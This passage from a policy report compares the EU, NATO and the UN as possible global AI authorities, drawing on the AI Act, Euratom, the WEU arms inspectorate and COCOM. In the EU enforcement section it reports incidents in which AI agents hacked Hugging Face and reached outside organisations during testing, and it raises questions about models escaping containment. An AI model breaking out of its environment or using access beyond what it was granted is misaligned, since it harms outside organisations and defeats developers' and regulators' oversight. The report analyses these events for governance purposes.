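| Whom it can bind | Countries, through the safeguards agreements they sign | Governments and coal and steel companies |
| What it can inspect | Declared nuclear sites, and more under the Additional Protocol | Company records |
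| How it can compel | Mild penalties and a report to the Security Council | Fines on companies, which national authorities had to enforce |
| How fast it can decide | Its Board votes by majority, but serious penalties depend on the Security Council | The High Authority decided most matters by majority, but needed ministers' approval for some |

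## The European Union as the governing body

The European Union comes closer than any other international organisation to having the powers an AI authority would need. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about frontier models, test them, have them taken off the European market and fine their developers. It can fine a company from anywhere in the world if the company offers a model in the EU's 27 member states, whereas the Coal and Steel Community could fine steel companies in six countries.

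### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, distinguishes a model from the systems that companies build on it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Developers have the heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of part of the Act, defines this as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread widely, and has a significant effect through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

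*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two ways for a model to enter this class. The law presumes that a model belongs if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It could therefore have designated DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third of that compute. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Better algorithms would therefore weaken the Act less than they would weaken a treaty with a fixed threshold.

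A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft. The duty to reduce risks includes risks that arise from a model's development, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, but Meta refused to sign.

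The Commission's AI Office does most of the supervision. Its powers over models come from *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* in the Commission's edition of the AI Act.

| Article | Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | To demand information | Require documents and answers from the developer |
| 92 | To inspect | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to its source code if necessary |
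| 93 | To forbid | Tell the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | To punish | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Of the six powers, the EU lacks ownership and the licensing half of the power to license or forbid. A developer needs no permission to train or release a model, so the Commission can step in only when it learns of a problem. It could order OpenAI to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but a recall would achieve much less if the developer had published the model for anyone to download.

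The fine may also be too small to deter a company racing its competitors. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of at most €600 million. If it thought it had an even chance of escaping detection, its expected loss would be at most €300 million, and a few months' lead could easily be worth more than that. Losing the European market would cost it more than the fine if it had enough customers there.

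### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, intended mainly to simplify the rules. The law postponed many of the rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own model, including the leading chatbots.

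The AI Office gained powers over these systems that it lacks over models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the new Articles 75a and 75c let the Office inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties until the company complies. Each day's penalty can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for the company with €20 billion in annual turnover. In countries that require a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge may refuse one that is arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether it is necessary.

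These inspections don't require the company's consent, and its home government can't veto them. But they apply only to AI systems and only on EU territory. To examine a model itself, the Commission has to rely on Article 92, which provides for technical access but not for visits to the data centre where the developer trained the model.

### The first enforcement steps

Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new that the Commission has linked a possible recall to actual incidents.

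Two of those incidents have become the first test of the Act. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. In the other, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said that the Office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

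The Commission has not yet opened a formal case. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted the Commission as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

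The AI Office has few people to oversee frontier AI developers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office can bring in outside experts, and there are only a few frontier developers. But a small team will find it hard to check a developer's claims independently, especially if several companies have incidents at once.

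The Commission is also less independent than an AI authority ought to be. Its members are forbidden to take instructions from governments, but it negotiates tariffs with Washington and would also be responsible for fining American AI companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission might therefore hesitate to punish an American developer even when its own experts had found a clear breach.

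### Models that companies use only internally

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because both happened during testing. The Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models used only for scientific research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* takes the narrow view that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

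Article 2(8) does not exclude testing "in real world conditions" from the Act. The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an agent that escapes by accident and hacks a real company.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls the status of internally used models an open question and examines the arguments on both sides. The Act also covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its "own use in the Union". A developer whose staff in Dublin used an unreleased system might therefore have to comply, while one that used it only in San Francisco might not. Another clause covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, which may be one reason the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected European organisations.

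Recital 97, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes. Those processes must not be essential to a product or service for others, and they must not affect people's rights. A model that helps engineers build the next commercial model could well fail the first of these conditions. The developer could reply that this work is scientific research, which Article 2(6) excludes from the Act.

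The Commission has a better argument when a model later reaches the European market. Pistillo points out that the developer is then required to have managed systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development. On this basis, Stanciuc reports, the Commission may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. It could punish a developer for carelessness before release. This argument would not cover a model that never reached the European market, however dangerous it was.

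A company that kept its strongest model in-house to automate its own research would therefore be among the hardest for the EU to regulate, although such a model might cause the most serious loss of control. California's law expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU could amend the AI Act to impose a similar duty on every developer that sells in Europe. The amendment would need the support of a majority of EU governments and the European Parliament, but no new treaty.

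### Military AI and developers abroad

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers the civilian uses of a model that also has military customers, but it would not cover a government laboratory that built superintelligence for its army. EU lawmakers could not remove this exclusion just by amending the Act, because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

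A more immediate problem is that nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. The Commission can fine them because they earn money in Europe, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or Beijing without the host government's consent.

Developers can also withhold their products from the EU. In 2024 Meta did this with its Llama models that could interpret images, citing regulatory uncertainty. A withdrawal deprives Europeans of a useful technology and the Commission of its influence over the company. A developer that left completely could continue training the same model elsewhere, and a government in a race with China might encourage it to.

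### Euratom as a precedent

The EU's members have already accepted much stronger control over another dangerous technology, nuclear energy. The six governments that founded the Coal and Steel Community signed the Euratom Treaty in 1957, when they had almost no commercial nuclear industry. Euratom is legally separate from the EU but has the same members and uses the same institutions. The treaty even gives Euratom a form of ownership of certain nuclear materials.

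Under Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty, the Community owns plutonium, enriched uranium and other special fissile materials. Article 87 gives the companies and governments that lawfully hold these materials an unlimited right to use and consume them. Euratom's supply agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear material.

The treaty gives the Commission unusually broad inspection powers. Operators must declare the technical characteristics of their plants and keep records of their material. Under Article 81, the Commission's inspectors have access at all times to all places, data and people that deal with the material. If a company resists, the president of the EU's Court of Justice must rule within three days on whether to order the inspection. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards.

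Article 83 lists four penalties, in order of severity:

1. A warning.
2. The loss of financial or technical assistance.
3. Up to four months under an administrator or board chosen jointly by the Commission and the host country.
4. The withdrawal of some or all of the nuclear material.

Euratom uses these powers unevenly. It carries out inspections routinely, but its ownership of fissile material is largely a formality. When the United Kingdom left, Euratom gave up its title to the material there, and none of it had to be moved. The supply agency mostly lets companies negotiate their own contracts before it signs them. France bypassed the agency, arguing that the supply rules had lapsed, but the Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971.

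The heavier penalties are rare. In 1990 the Commission placed a German fuel factory in Lingen under administration for four months because the factory had shipped enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. The court upheld the decision in 1993. In 2006 the Commission only warned the operator of Britain's Sellafield site over its nuclear accounting.

An agency for AI chips modelled on Euratom could work in a similar way. The EU would hold formal title to every advanced AI chip in its territory, and companies would keep the right to use them. A supply agency would record each sale. Anyone planning a large data centre would declare its design before opening it, and inspectors could compare the chips and usage records with the declarations at any time.

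Placing a company under administration might be the most useful penalty to copy. Removing thousands of chips would take time and would also cut off hospitals and businesses that relied on the data centre. Administrators could instead stop the forbidden training run, preserve the records and let ordinary services continue. Four months of administration would cover about the length of a large training run. The administrators would need technical experts because they could not rely on the company's staff to tell them what each computing job was doing.

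Formal ownership of chips would add less than these other powers. Ownership would make it legally easier to take chips from an offender, but ordinary laws could also authorise confiscation. It would not make a chip's computations easier to see, nor would it bring back a model that had already left the site.

Such a scheme would also cover little frontier training, since most of it takes place outside Europe, and it might lead developers to avoid building data centres in the EU. Euratom has a military gap too. Under Article 84, its safeguards do not extend to material being specially processed for defence, or to such material once it is in a military establishment. France built its nuclear arsenal while it was a member of Euratom.

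Even so, Euratom shows how a regional authority could fit into a global one. Under an agreement from the 1970s, its inspectors work alongside those of the IAEA, which uses Euratom's findings but also checks them independently. European inspectors could work with a future international AI agency in the same way. The agency would then need fewer staff of its own, although China would presumably want the right to check the European inspectors' work.

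### Why the EU cannot become a global body

The EU's membership rule prevents it from becoming the world's AI authority. Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, only a European state that respects the EU's values may apply to join. The member states turned down Morocco's application in 1987 because Morocco was not in Europe. The United States and China therefore could not join. The required values include democracy, which would also exclude China.

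Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU can act only where its members have given it powers. The AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise rules for the common market, which helps explain why it focuses on products that companies sell. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a ban on most tobacco advertising that rested on the same power, because much of the ban neither made trade easier nor removed distortions of competition. A ban on training models that no company meant to sell could face the same objection.

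Member states can give the EU new powers by amending its treaties, but every country must ratify the change. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and accepted it in a second referendum in 2009. One sceptical government or electorate could therefore delay new EU powers over AI for years, and the amendment would still not bind the United States or China.

### Setting rules through the market

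The EU can influence companies by controlling access to its roughly 450 million consumers, even if it cannot govern the world directly. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company may prefer to follow the strictest rules everywhere if that is cheaper than making a separate product for each market. For example, Apple changed the iPhone's charging port worldwide in 2023, before an EU law requiring a common charger took effect.

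In Bradford's account, regulators need a large market, as well as the will and expertise to enforce strict rules. Their targets must be unable to escape those rules easily, and companies must find it impractical or too expensive to treat markets separately.

Frontier AI meets this last condition only in part. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so EU rules on how a company trains its models could affect users everywhere. But a company can easily offer a model in one country and block it in another, and it can add filters only for European users. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for safety tests during development than for rules on what a finished product may do.

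Market pressure can work quickly, as it did in Italy. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day, then restored it four weeks later after adding privacy information and an age check. But those demands were easy to meet, and a company would be much less willing to give up a lead in AI to keep its Italian customers.

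The EU could put more pressure on developers by requiring them to get approval before releasing a model. It already does this for many new medicines. The European Medicines Agency assesses them, and the Commission decides whether companies may sell them. Licensing would let the Commission examine a model before people came to depend on it. The main drawback would be delay, and some developers might launch elsewhere first, as drug companies sometimes do. The EU would also need a much larger evaluation team.

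Support for strict rules is uncertain even within the EU. In September, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) asked whether the Act would have a Brussels effect at all. The Omnibus is mixed evidence, since lawmakers relaxed many of the Act's rules but strengthened central enforcement.

### Forming the core of a coalition

The EU would have more influence with partners. It could recognise another country's AI law as equivalent to its own and allow that country's licensed models into its market without a second assessment. The Commission already makes similar decisions on data protection, and its recognition of Japan's rules in 2019 lets companies transfer personal data there freely. An AI version would resemble the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed, with the Commission or a joint board assessing each country.

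The coalition could also withhold chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The EU has common rules on exporting sensitive goods, but national authorities issue the licences, so the Dutch government would have to agree. Japan and South Korea could add pressure by restricting exports of their own chipmaking tools and memory chips.

Such a group could probably influence countries trying to reach the frontier, or a company that depended on foreign sales. It would have great difficulty restraining the United States, for the same reasons that most ways of compelling a great power have limited effect. The coalition could be powerful if the American government supported it, but China would then see it as another attempt to hold back Chinese industry. The EU's best contribution might be to keep common rules and trained inspectors ready until the United States, China or both wanted an agreement.

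### Founding a separate body

The EU could also start an organisation that non-European countries could join. Judit Bayer, a Hungarian legal scholar, has proposed one in two versions. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) calls it the Global AI Treaty Organisation. The fuller version, *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, renames it the International AI Governance Organisation.

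Bayer proposes a body with one task, preventing AI catastrophes. The EU would bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society but leave privacy, content rules and other divisive subjects out of the founding charter. States could veto the basic standards but not technical enforcement. In an emergency, a response team and a scientific board could meet within hours.

The body would control access to powerful models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections that let other software send requests to a model. Bayer thinks that developers can copy or create data and algorithms too easily for these to serve as a point of control, and that strict limits on training could drive it underground. Most outside software reaches the leading commercial models through APIs, so the body would operate in four steps:

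1. A developer registers each API that gives access to a high-risk model.
2. It accepts the body's safety conditions by contract and applies them to its customers.
3. Auditors check that it keeps the conditions.
4. If it breaks them, the body removes the API from the register and revokes its access keys.

The model for this is ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names. Bayer suggests that ICANN create an address ending, ".aiapi", for licensed APIs, so that customers and monitoring software could recognise them.

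This approach would be most useful against misuse. If a criminal used a licensed model to plan attacks, the developer could cut off access, and other developers could learn of the case. The approach also covers how people use finished models, which many chip-based proposals barely address. Its narrow mandate makes it easier for governments with very different values to take part.

Bayer acknowledges several ways around the system. Developers could use unregistered or cloned APIs, or run a model in a system with no outside connection. A superintelligent AI could act through people without any API, and several narrow systems could together be as dangerous as a general one. Large companies or powerful states might also capture the organisation.

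The comparison with ICANN is weaker than Bayer suggests. An internet address outside the shared directory does not work for most users, so website owners have a strong reason to follow ICANN's rules. An unregistered AI API would still work at an ordinary web address. Governments would have to require cloud companies and customers to avoid it, so the scheme would need the state coercion that Bayer hopes to avoid. The earlier version is more realistic on this point because it leaves enforcement to the member states.

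API licences would also have done little to prevent the summer's incidents, which began inside the developers' own testing environments. They would not control models that people can download and run on their own computers. They could supplement supervision of training but not replace it.

The EU could make registration compulsory in its own market, which would give the new body some authority from the start. The EU might struggle to present itself as a neutral founder, though. Bayer credits it with diplomatic neutrality, but American officials have long complained about its treatment of their technology companies. A founding group that included Japan, India or Brazil would be more likely to persuade other countries that the body was not an extension of European law.

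### The five tests

The EU's main strength is its power to bind companies, and its main weakness is its membership. Its speed varies by decision. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, which is fast for the EU, while the AI Act took more than three years. The Commission had not opened a case over the Hugging Face hack almost five months after OpenAI disclosed it. Lawmakers could add an emergency procedure modelled on Euratom's three-day ruling, but it would work only where the Commission had access to the model or the site.

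| Test | The EU today | With powers it could realistically gain |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 27 European states, without the United States or China | More European members and some outside partners, but still neither of the two leaders |
| Whom it can bind | Its members, and companies from any country that sell in its market | The same companies' internal models too |
| What it can inspect | Models through technical access, and premises in the EU for some AI systems | Chips and data centres throughout the EU, but foreign sites only with their governments' consent |
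| How it can compel | Fines and removal from its market | Larger fines, approval before release, and limits on chipmaking tools if the Dutch government agrees |
| How fast it can decide | Months for an investigation and years for a treaty change | Days for an emergency order within the EU |

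## NATO as the governing body

Unlike the European Union, NATO includes the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The military alliance has 32 North American and European members, including the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

NATO has other features that would be useful in an AI authority. Its members exchange military secrets under common security rules, and a 1964 agreement lets the United States share some nuclear weapons information with its allies. Inspectors at a frontier AI laboratory would need similar trust. Each member keeps an ambassador at the headquarters in Brussels, and a military command is on duty at all times. The alliance owns a fleet of radar planes with multinational crews, so it has some experience of ownership, the highest of the six powers. Its members also have the armed forces to destroy a data centre as a last resort.

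Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for turning NATO into an AI authority. The nearest proposals give it a supporting role. Tucker (2025), in *Civil sector vulnerabilities and NATO's strategic role*, argues that NATO should complement civilian governance, because hospitals and other essential services increasingly depend on AI from opaque international supply chains. Wendy Anderson and Martijn Rasser, writing in Breaking Defense, want NATO to help European technology companies grow, which is very different from restraining them.

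### What the treaty allows

Article 9 of the *North Atlantic Treaty*, signed in 1949, creates a Council on which every NATO member has a seat, and lets it set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs. The Council could therefore found an AI agency without a new treaty. In June 2021 NATO leaders agreed to launch DIANA, an agency that runs competitions for technology start-ups, and it opened its first challenges two years later. However, none of the treaty's 14 articles gives the alliance power over companies. A NATO agency could test a model that OpenAI volunteered, but only the American government could make OpenAI hand one over.

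The Council decides by consensus. In NATO's own words, "there is no voting at NATO", so members talk until they reach a decision all of them can accept. The time this takes varies widely. After the September 2001 attacks on the United States, the allies took about a day to invoke Article 5, the mutual defence clause. Sweden applied to join in May 2022 but had to wait until March 2024, because first Türkiye and then Hungary held up its membership.

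FOI (2024), Sweden's defence research agency, points out that the treaty does not mention the consensus rule, which grew out of practice. Some American senators wanted to abolish the rule in 2003, after the allies quarrelled over Iraq. Members could in principle adopt majority voting for AI without amending the treaty. In practice, all of them would have to accept the change, including the United States, which has the most to fear from a vote on frontier AI.

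Article 5 is of little use against dangerous AI development. It applies to an armed attack, and even then each ally takes only "such action as it deems necessary". The allies have accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could qualify, so an AI agent acting on a hostile government's orders might trigger it. An agent that accidentally escaped from a laboratory in California would not, and neither would training a dangerous model. Article 4 fits better, because it lets any member call for consultations when it feels threatened. If an American agent broke into a European ally's health portal, that ally could demand a meeting, but it could not use Article 4 to obtain the developer's records.

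Under Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty, only European states can be invited to join, which excludes Japan and South Korea as well as China. Every existing member must agree to the invitation. Any member can leave on a year's notice, and the treaty has no procedure for suspending or expelling one.

### What NATO does on AI today

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, contains six principles for military AI. Allies must use AI lawfully, and people must remain accountable for what it does. Systems must be reliable, reviewers must be able to understand and trace how they work, and developers must try to reduce bias. The remaining principle, governability, includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are a baseline for the allies and, according to NATO, do not "affect or supersede" their existing obligations.

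The allies revised the strategy in July 2024 to account for generative AI. NATO's summary of the new version mentions frontier models, mainly as something the alliance should use as soon as possible. It also calls for common ways to test military AI, using the test centres affiliated with DIANA, which numbered 182 by then.

A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, set up in October 2022, turns the principles into practice. NATO's *Innovation and technology* says the Board's members represent government, universities, companies and civil society, and that they began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023. The Board is a forum and cannot order an ally to withdraw a weapon. NATO's many other military standards, on matters from ammunition to radio, similarly rely on governments, which agree on them so that their forces can fight together and then implement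 them individually.

Standards like these could still influence developers if armies refused to buy uncertified systems. A company would then have a reason to certify the product it sold to armies, but no reason to show anyone the stronger model it was training next.

NATO's decisions in 2026 aimed to get AI into service faster. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), issued on 8 July, NATO leaders announced that they were building a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models", and endorsed a package to help new suppliers expand production. Two weeks earlier, NATO (2026) had brought its version of the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders make sense of battlefield data, to full technical capability. In March, OpenAI was considering a contract to supply NATO's unclassified networks, according to GDN Online.

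All of this concerns how allied forces use AI and does not limit how a company develops a frontier model. NATO's role as a customer would also make it an awkward regulator. Under a 2025 plan, allies aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months, so officials judging a model's safety would know that their own armies were waiting for it.

### The agency that inspected allies' weapons

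Western allies once agreed to inspect each other's armaments, but through an organisation separate from NATO. After the French parliament rejected a European army in August 1954, France still wanted some check on West German rearmament. That October, France, West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to form the Western European Union (WEU). West Germany would also join NATO. It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and accepted limits on missiles, warships and bombers. To avoid singling out West Germany, all seven countries accepted the same inspectorate, the Agency for the Control of Armaments.

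The texts, reprinted in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*, gave the Agency strong powers. Members had to declare their stocks of major weapons every year. Inspectors had "free access on demand" to factories and depots on the European mainland, except for depots and forces under NATO authority. They could also see the accounts. If they found a breach, the WEU's council decided by majority vote how to respond. A majority could even limit the nuclear weapons that France kept on the mainland. The officials had to follow NATO's security code, and an AI inspectorate could copy this arrangement.

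The Agency was much weaker in practice. Raflik's *Arms control* says it had about 20 experts, who worked in teams of three and warned governments before they came. Britain had kept its own territory out of the scheme and then argued that its depots on the continent belonged to NATO. France refused to put its nuclear weapons under WEU supervision, and in 1970 it "forgot" to declare fighter jets it had built for Israel. CVCE's *Armaments control* shows that inspectors who visited French depots in the first years found considerable differences between the declared quantities and the depots' own records. Inspecting private arms factories required a further convention to protect their owners' rights. Governments signed it in December 1957, but Hansard (1963), the British parliamentary record, shows that France and Italy had not ratified it more than five years later.

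The German promise also had a gap in that it covered only what West Germany made on its own soil. In November 1957 France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to work together on weapons, including nuclear ones, and told the WEU afterwards. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear part the following year. An AI agreement that bound countries only on their own territory would have the same gap, because a company can rent a data centre in a neighbouring country far more easily than a government can build a bomb there.

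Despite all this, Raflik credits the Agency with restoring trust between France and West Germany, which was its main purpose. It carried out 22 inspections in West Germany in 1962, according to Hansard (1963). As trust grew, the members relaxed the German limits, and they lifted the last limits on warships in 1980. In 1984 the WEU's ministers called most of the Agency's controls "superfluous" and decided to end those on conventional weapons by January 1986, while keeping those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (WEU, 1984). The WEU closed in 2011.

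The Agency could reassure France because West Germany had agreed to the limits to gain its allies' acceptance. It could do little about members that wanted to keep a weapon to themselves. In an AI version, the United States would be in France's position rather than West Germany's, because it would have the most to hide and could refuse an inspection without losing its place in the alliance.

### COCOM and the Western embargo

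The second precedent from the Cold War is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which the United States and its allies founded in 1949 to control their exports and keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, counts 17 eventual members: the NATO countries of the time except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. A staff of about 20 worked in an annex of the American embassy in Paris, and delegates met every week.

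COCOM's members kept three lists, covering nuclear goods, weapons, and civilian goods with military uses. All members had to agree to any change to a list, and the third list caused most of the quarrels because it affected ordinary trade. COCOM had no founding treaty and could not force a member to follow its recommendations. Each government licensed its own exporters. To stop goods from being diverted on the way, the importing country certified the purchase and later confirmed delivery.

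COCOM's effect is hard to measure. Soviet computers lagged years behind Western ones, but central planning was also to blame. COCOM's best-known failure came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Both companies came from member countries, but COCOM had no penalty for them, so national authorities had to act. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the US Congress restricted the company's sales in America.

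COCOM lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Members worried about their exporters' competitiveness, resented American dominance of the committee, and feared that the embargo was holding back market reforms in Russia. They closed the committee on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Like COCOM, it works by consensus, so Russia can block a new control on chip technology. When the United States wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China in 2023, it negotiated with them directly.

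The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* called that year for a new COCOM, this time with effective enforcement, because American controls alone would not be enough against a country as integrated into the world economy as China. That integration would also make the new embargo harder to maintain than the old one, since the Soviet Union was never such an important customer. A more basic limitation of COCOM as a model for governing AI is that it restricted its members' exports but not their own research, so a similar committee might keep chips from China but would not make an American company train its models more carefully.

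### NATO as a global regulator

The best argument for giving NATO a worldwide role is that it can act when the UN Security Council is deadlocked. In 1999 it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without the Council's authorisation, which Russia and China would have vetoed. If a small country hosted an uncontrolled superintelligence project, NATO might be the only organisation able and willing to stop it.

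But China, unlike Yugoslavia, can strike back at the United States. Force would be a last resort even against a small country, and an authority's daily work depends on governments letting inspectors in. China could not join NATO, and its government would treat a NATO inspector in a Beijing data centre as an enemy officer. Article 10 might not exclude Russia, which is partly in Europe, but the leaders at Ankara called it a "long-term threat". Neither country would believe NATO's assurance that an American model was safe, particularly if allied armies were using it.

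NATO's membership alone therefore rules it out as a global regulator. A different treaty or voting rule would not help, because the alliance exists to defend its members against some of the countries the regulator would most need to include.

### The core of an allied bloc

A group of allies that governed its own frontier AI is more plausible. Belfield's joint venture would need such a group, and so would any serious attempt to withhold chips as a sanction. The group could coordinate export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, as COCOM did for earlier technologies. It could also set common security rules to stop spies from stealing models. Its members could test each other's models before release, using inspectors who already had security clearance.

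NATO would bring useful experience to the second and third tasks. Some members could also start without the rest, as they did with the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups and includes only 24 of the 32 allies. But NATO's membership is badly suited to export controls. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are essential to the chip supply, are outside the alliance, while many members make no advanced chips and could still block a decision. COCOM's founders solved a similar problem by creating a separate committee that Japan could join.

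Supporters of a bloc hope that a longer lead would give its members time to be careful. Suppose Western developers are three months ahead of China and a thorough safety evaluation takes four months. They would fall a month behind if they waited for the result. If joint chip controls stretched the lead to eight months, they could finish the evaluation and still be four months ahead. A common rule would also stop American companies from undercutting each other on safety, which they now have a strong incentive to do.

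Nothing would oblige the members to spend the extra months on safety. Trump cited the American lead as a reason not to cooperate with China, and governments that had paid for a lead might well prefer to extend it. China would also respond, perhaps by putting more money into its own chips, stealing more, or taking more risks with its own models to catch up. It would have less reason to trust a promise of mutual restraint, because a bloc with a commanding lead could break the promise and win. Putting the bloc inside a military alliance would confirm China's worst interpretation of it. Turobov, Coyle and Harding warn in *Moving beyond competition* that treating AI as a zero-sum contest already threatens international stability.

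Laboratories in the West could become safer even as the overall race speeds up. Which effect matters more depends on what the bloc offers China. COCOM had nothing to offer the Soviet Union in return for good behaviour. An AI bloc could offer to relax its chip controls if China accepted the same limits and inspections as the bloc's members. A civilian organisation could probably make that deal more easily than a NATO body could.

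### The strain between America and Europe in 2026

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could in effect license and forbid frontier models without giving its allies a say. The Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most cyber-capable models and barred foreign nationals from using them, which forced the company to shut them down worldwide. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The White House also limited OpenAI's latest model to a small group of approved American firms.

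European governments wanted access, and the question was a concern at the Ankara summit a week later, though hardly anyone expected it on the formal agenda. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they have no consensus. An AI authority that did the same would avoid the disputes it was created to settle.

The wider alliance was also under strain. Spain had refused to let American forces use its jointly operated bases for the war against Iran, and Italy had raised legal objections. In June the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called such refusals "shameful" and announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. Fix and Terkhorn (2026), in *At the NATO Summit, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling*, expected the United States to keep withdrawing whatever happened at the Ankara summit. The Polish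 institute PISM, in *The Ankara Summit* (2026), judged that the summit had eased the tension but still expected a smaller American role. RBC-Ukraine's *US opposes Ukraine's participation* (2026) reported in February that Washington had also pressed allies not to invite Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand to the summit's official meetings. A bloc to control chips would need at least Japan and South Korea.

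Many Europeans have concluded that they should depend less on American AI. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), published in November by the Estonian think tank ICDS, urges European allies to develop the ability to use advanced models in defence without the United States and to build a complete AI industry of their own. If they succeed, there will be more frontier developers to supervise and less American influence over them. If the United States withdraws far enough from NATO, the alliance will lose its one clear advantage over the EU as a home for an AI authority.

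The dispute over access could also lead to a deal. Europeans now have a strong reason to want guaranteed access to American models, and they control ASML's machines, which the United States wants kept from China. They could offer firm export controls in return for access and a right to test models before release. If Leicht is right that Washington needs little from others on AI, it would probably turn the offer down, at least while it can get Dutch cooperation by direct pressure.

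### The five tests

NATO's membership suits the role better than the EU's because it includes the United States, and NATO can decide faster in an emergency that all its members recognise. It is much less able than the EU to bind and inspect companies, and the bloc version would depend on powers that national governments kept.

| Test | NATO today | As the core of an allied bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 32 countries, including the United States but not China, Japan or South Korea | The same countries with Asian chipmakers as partners, but still not China |
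| Whom it can bind | Governments, when all of them agree, and no companies | Companies, through laws that each member passes and enforces |
| What it can inspect | Its own systems, and those that allies or companies offer for testing | Models and data centres in member countries, if the United States accepts a treaty like the WEU's |
| How it can compel | No penalties for members; armed force against an outside attacker | Joint chip controls against outsiders, but very little against the United States |
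| How fast it can decide | About a day when everyone agrees; otherwise months, years or never | The same, unless members accept majority votes |

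## The United Nations and its agencies as the governing body

Unlike the EU and NATO, the United Nations includes both the United States and China, along with nearly every other country. But a proposal to let "the UN" govern AI can mean the General Assembly, the Security Council or one of the UN's agencies, which have very different powers.

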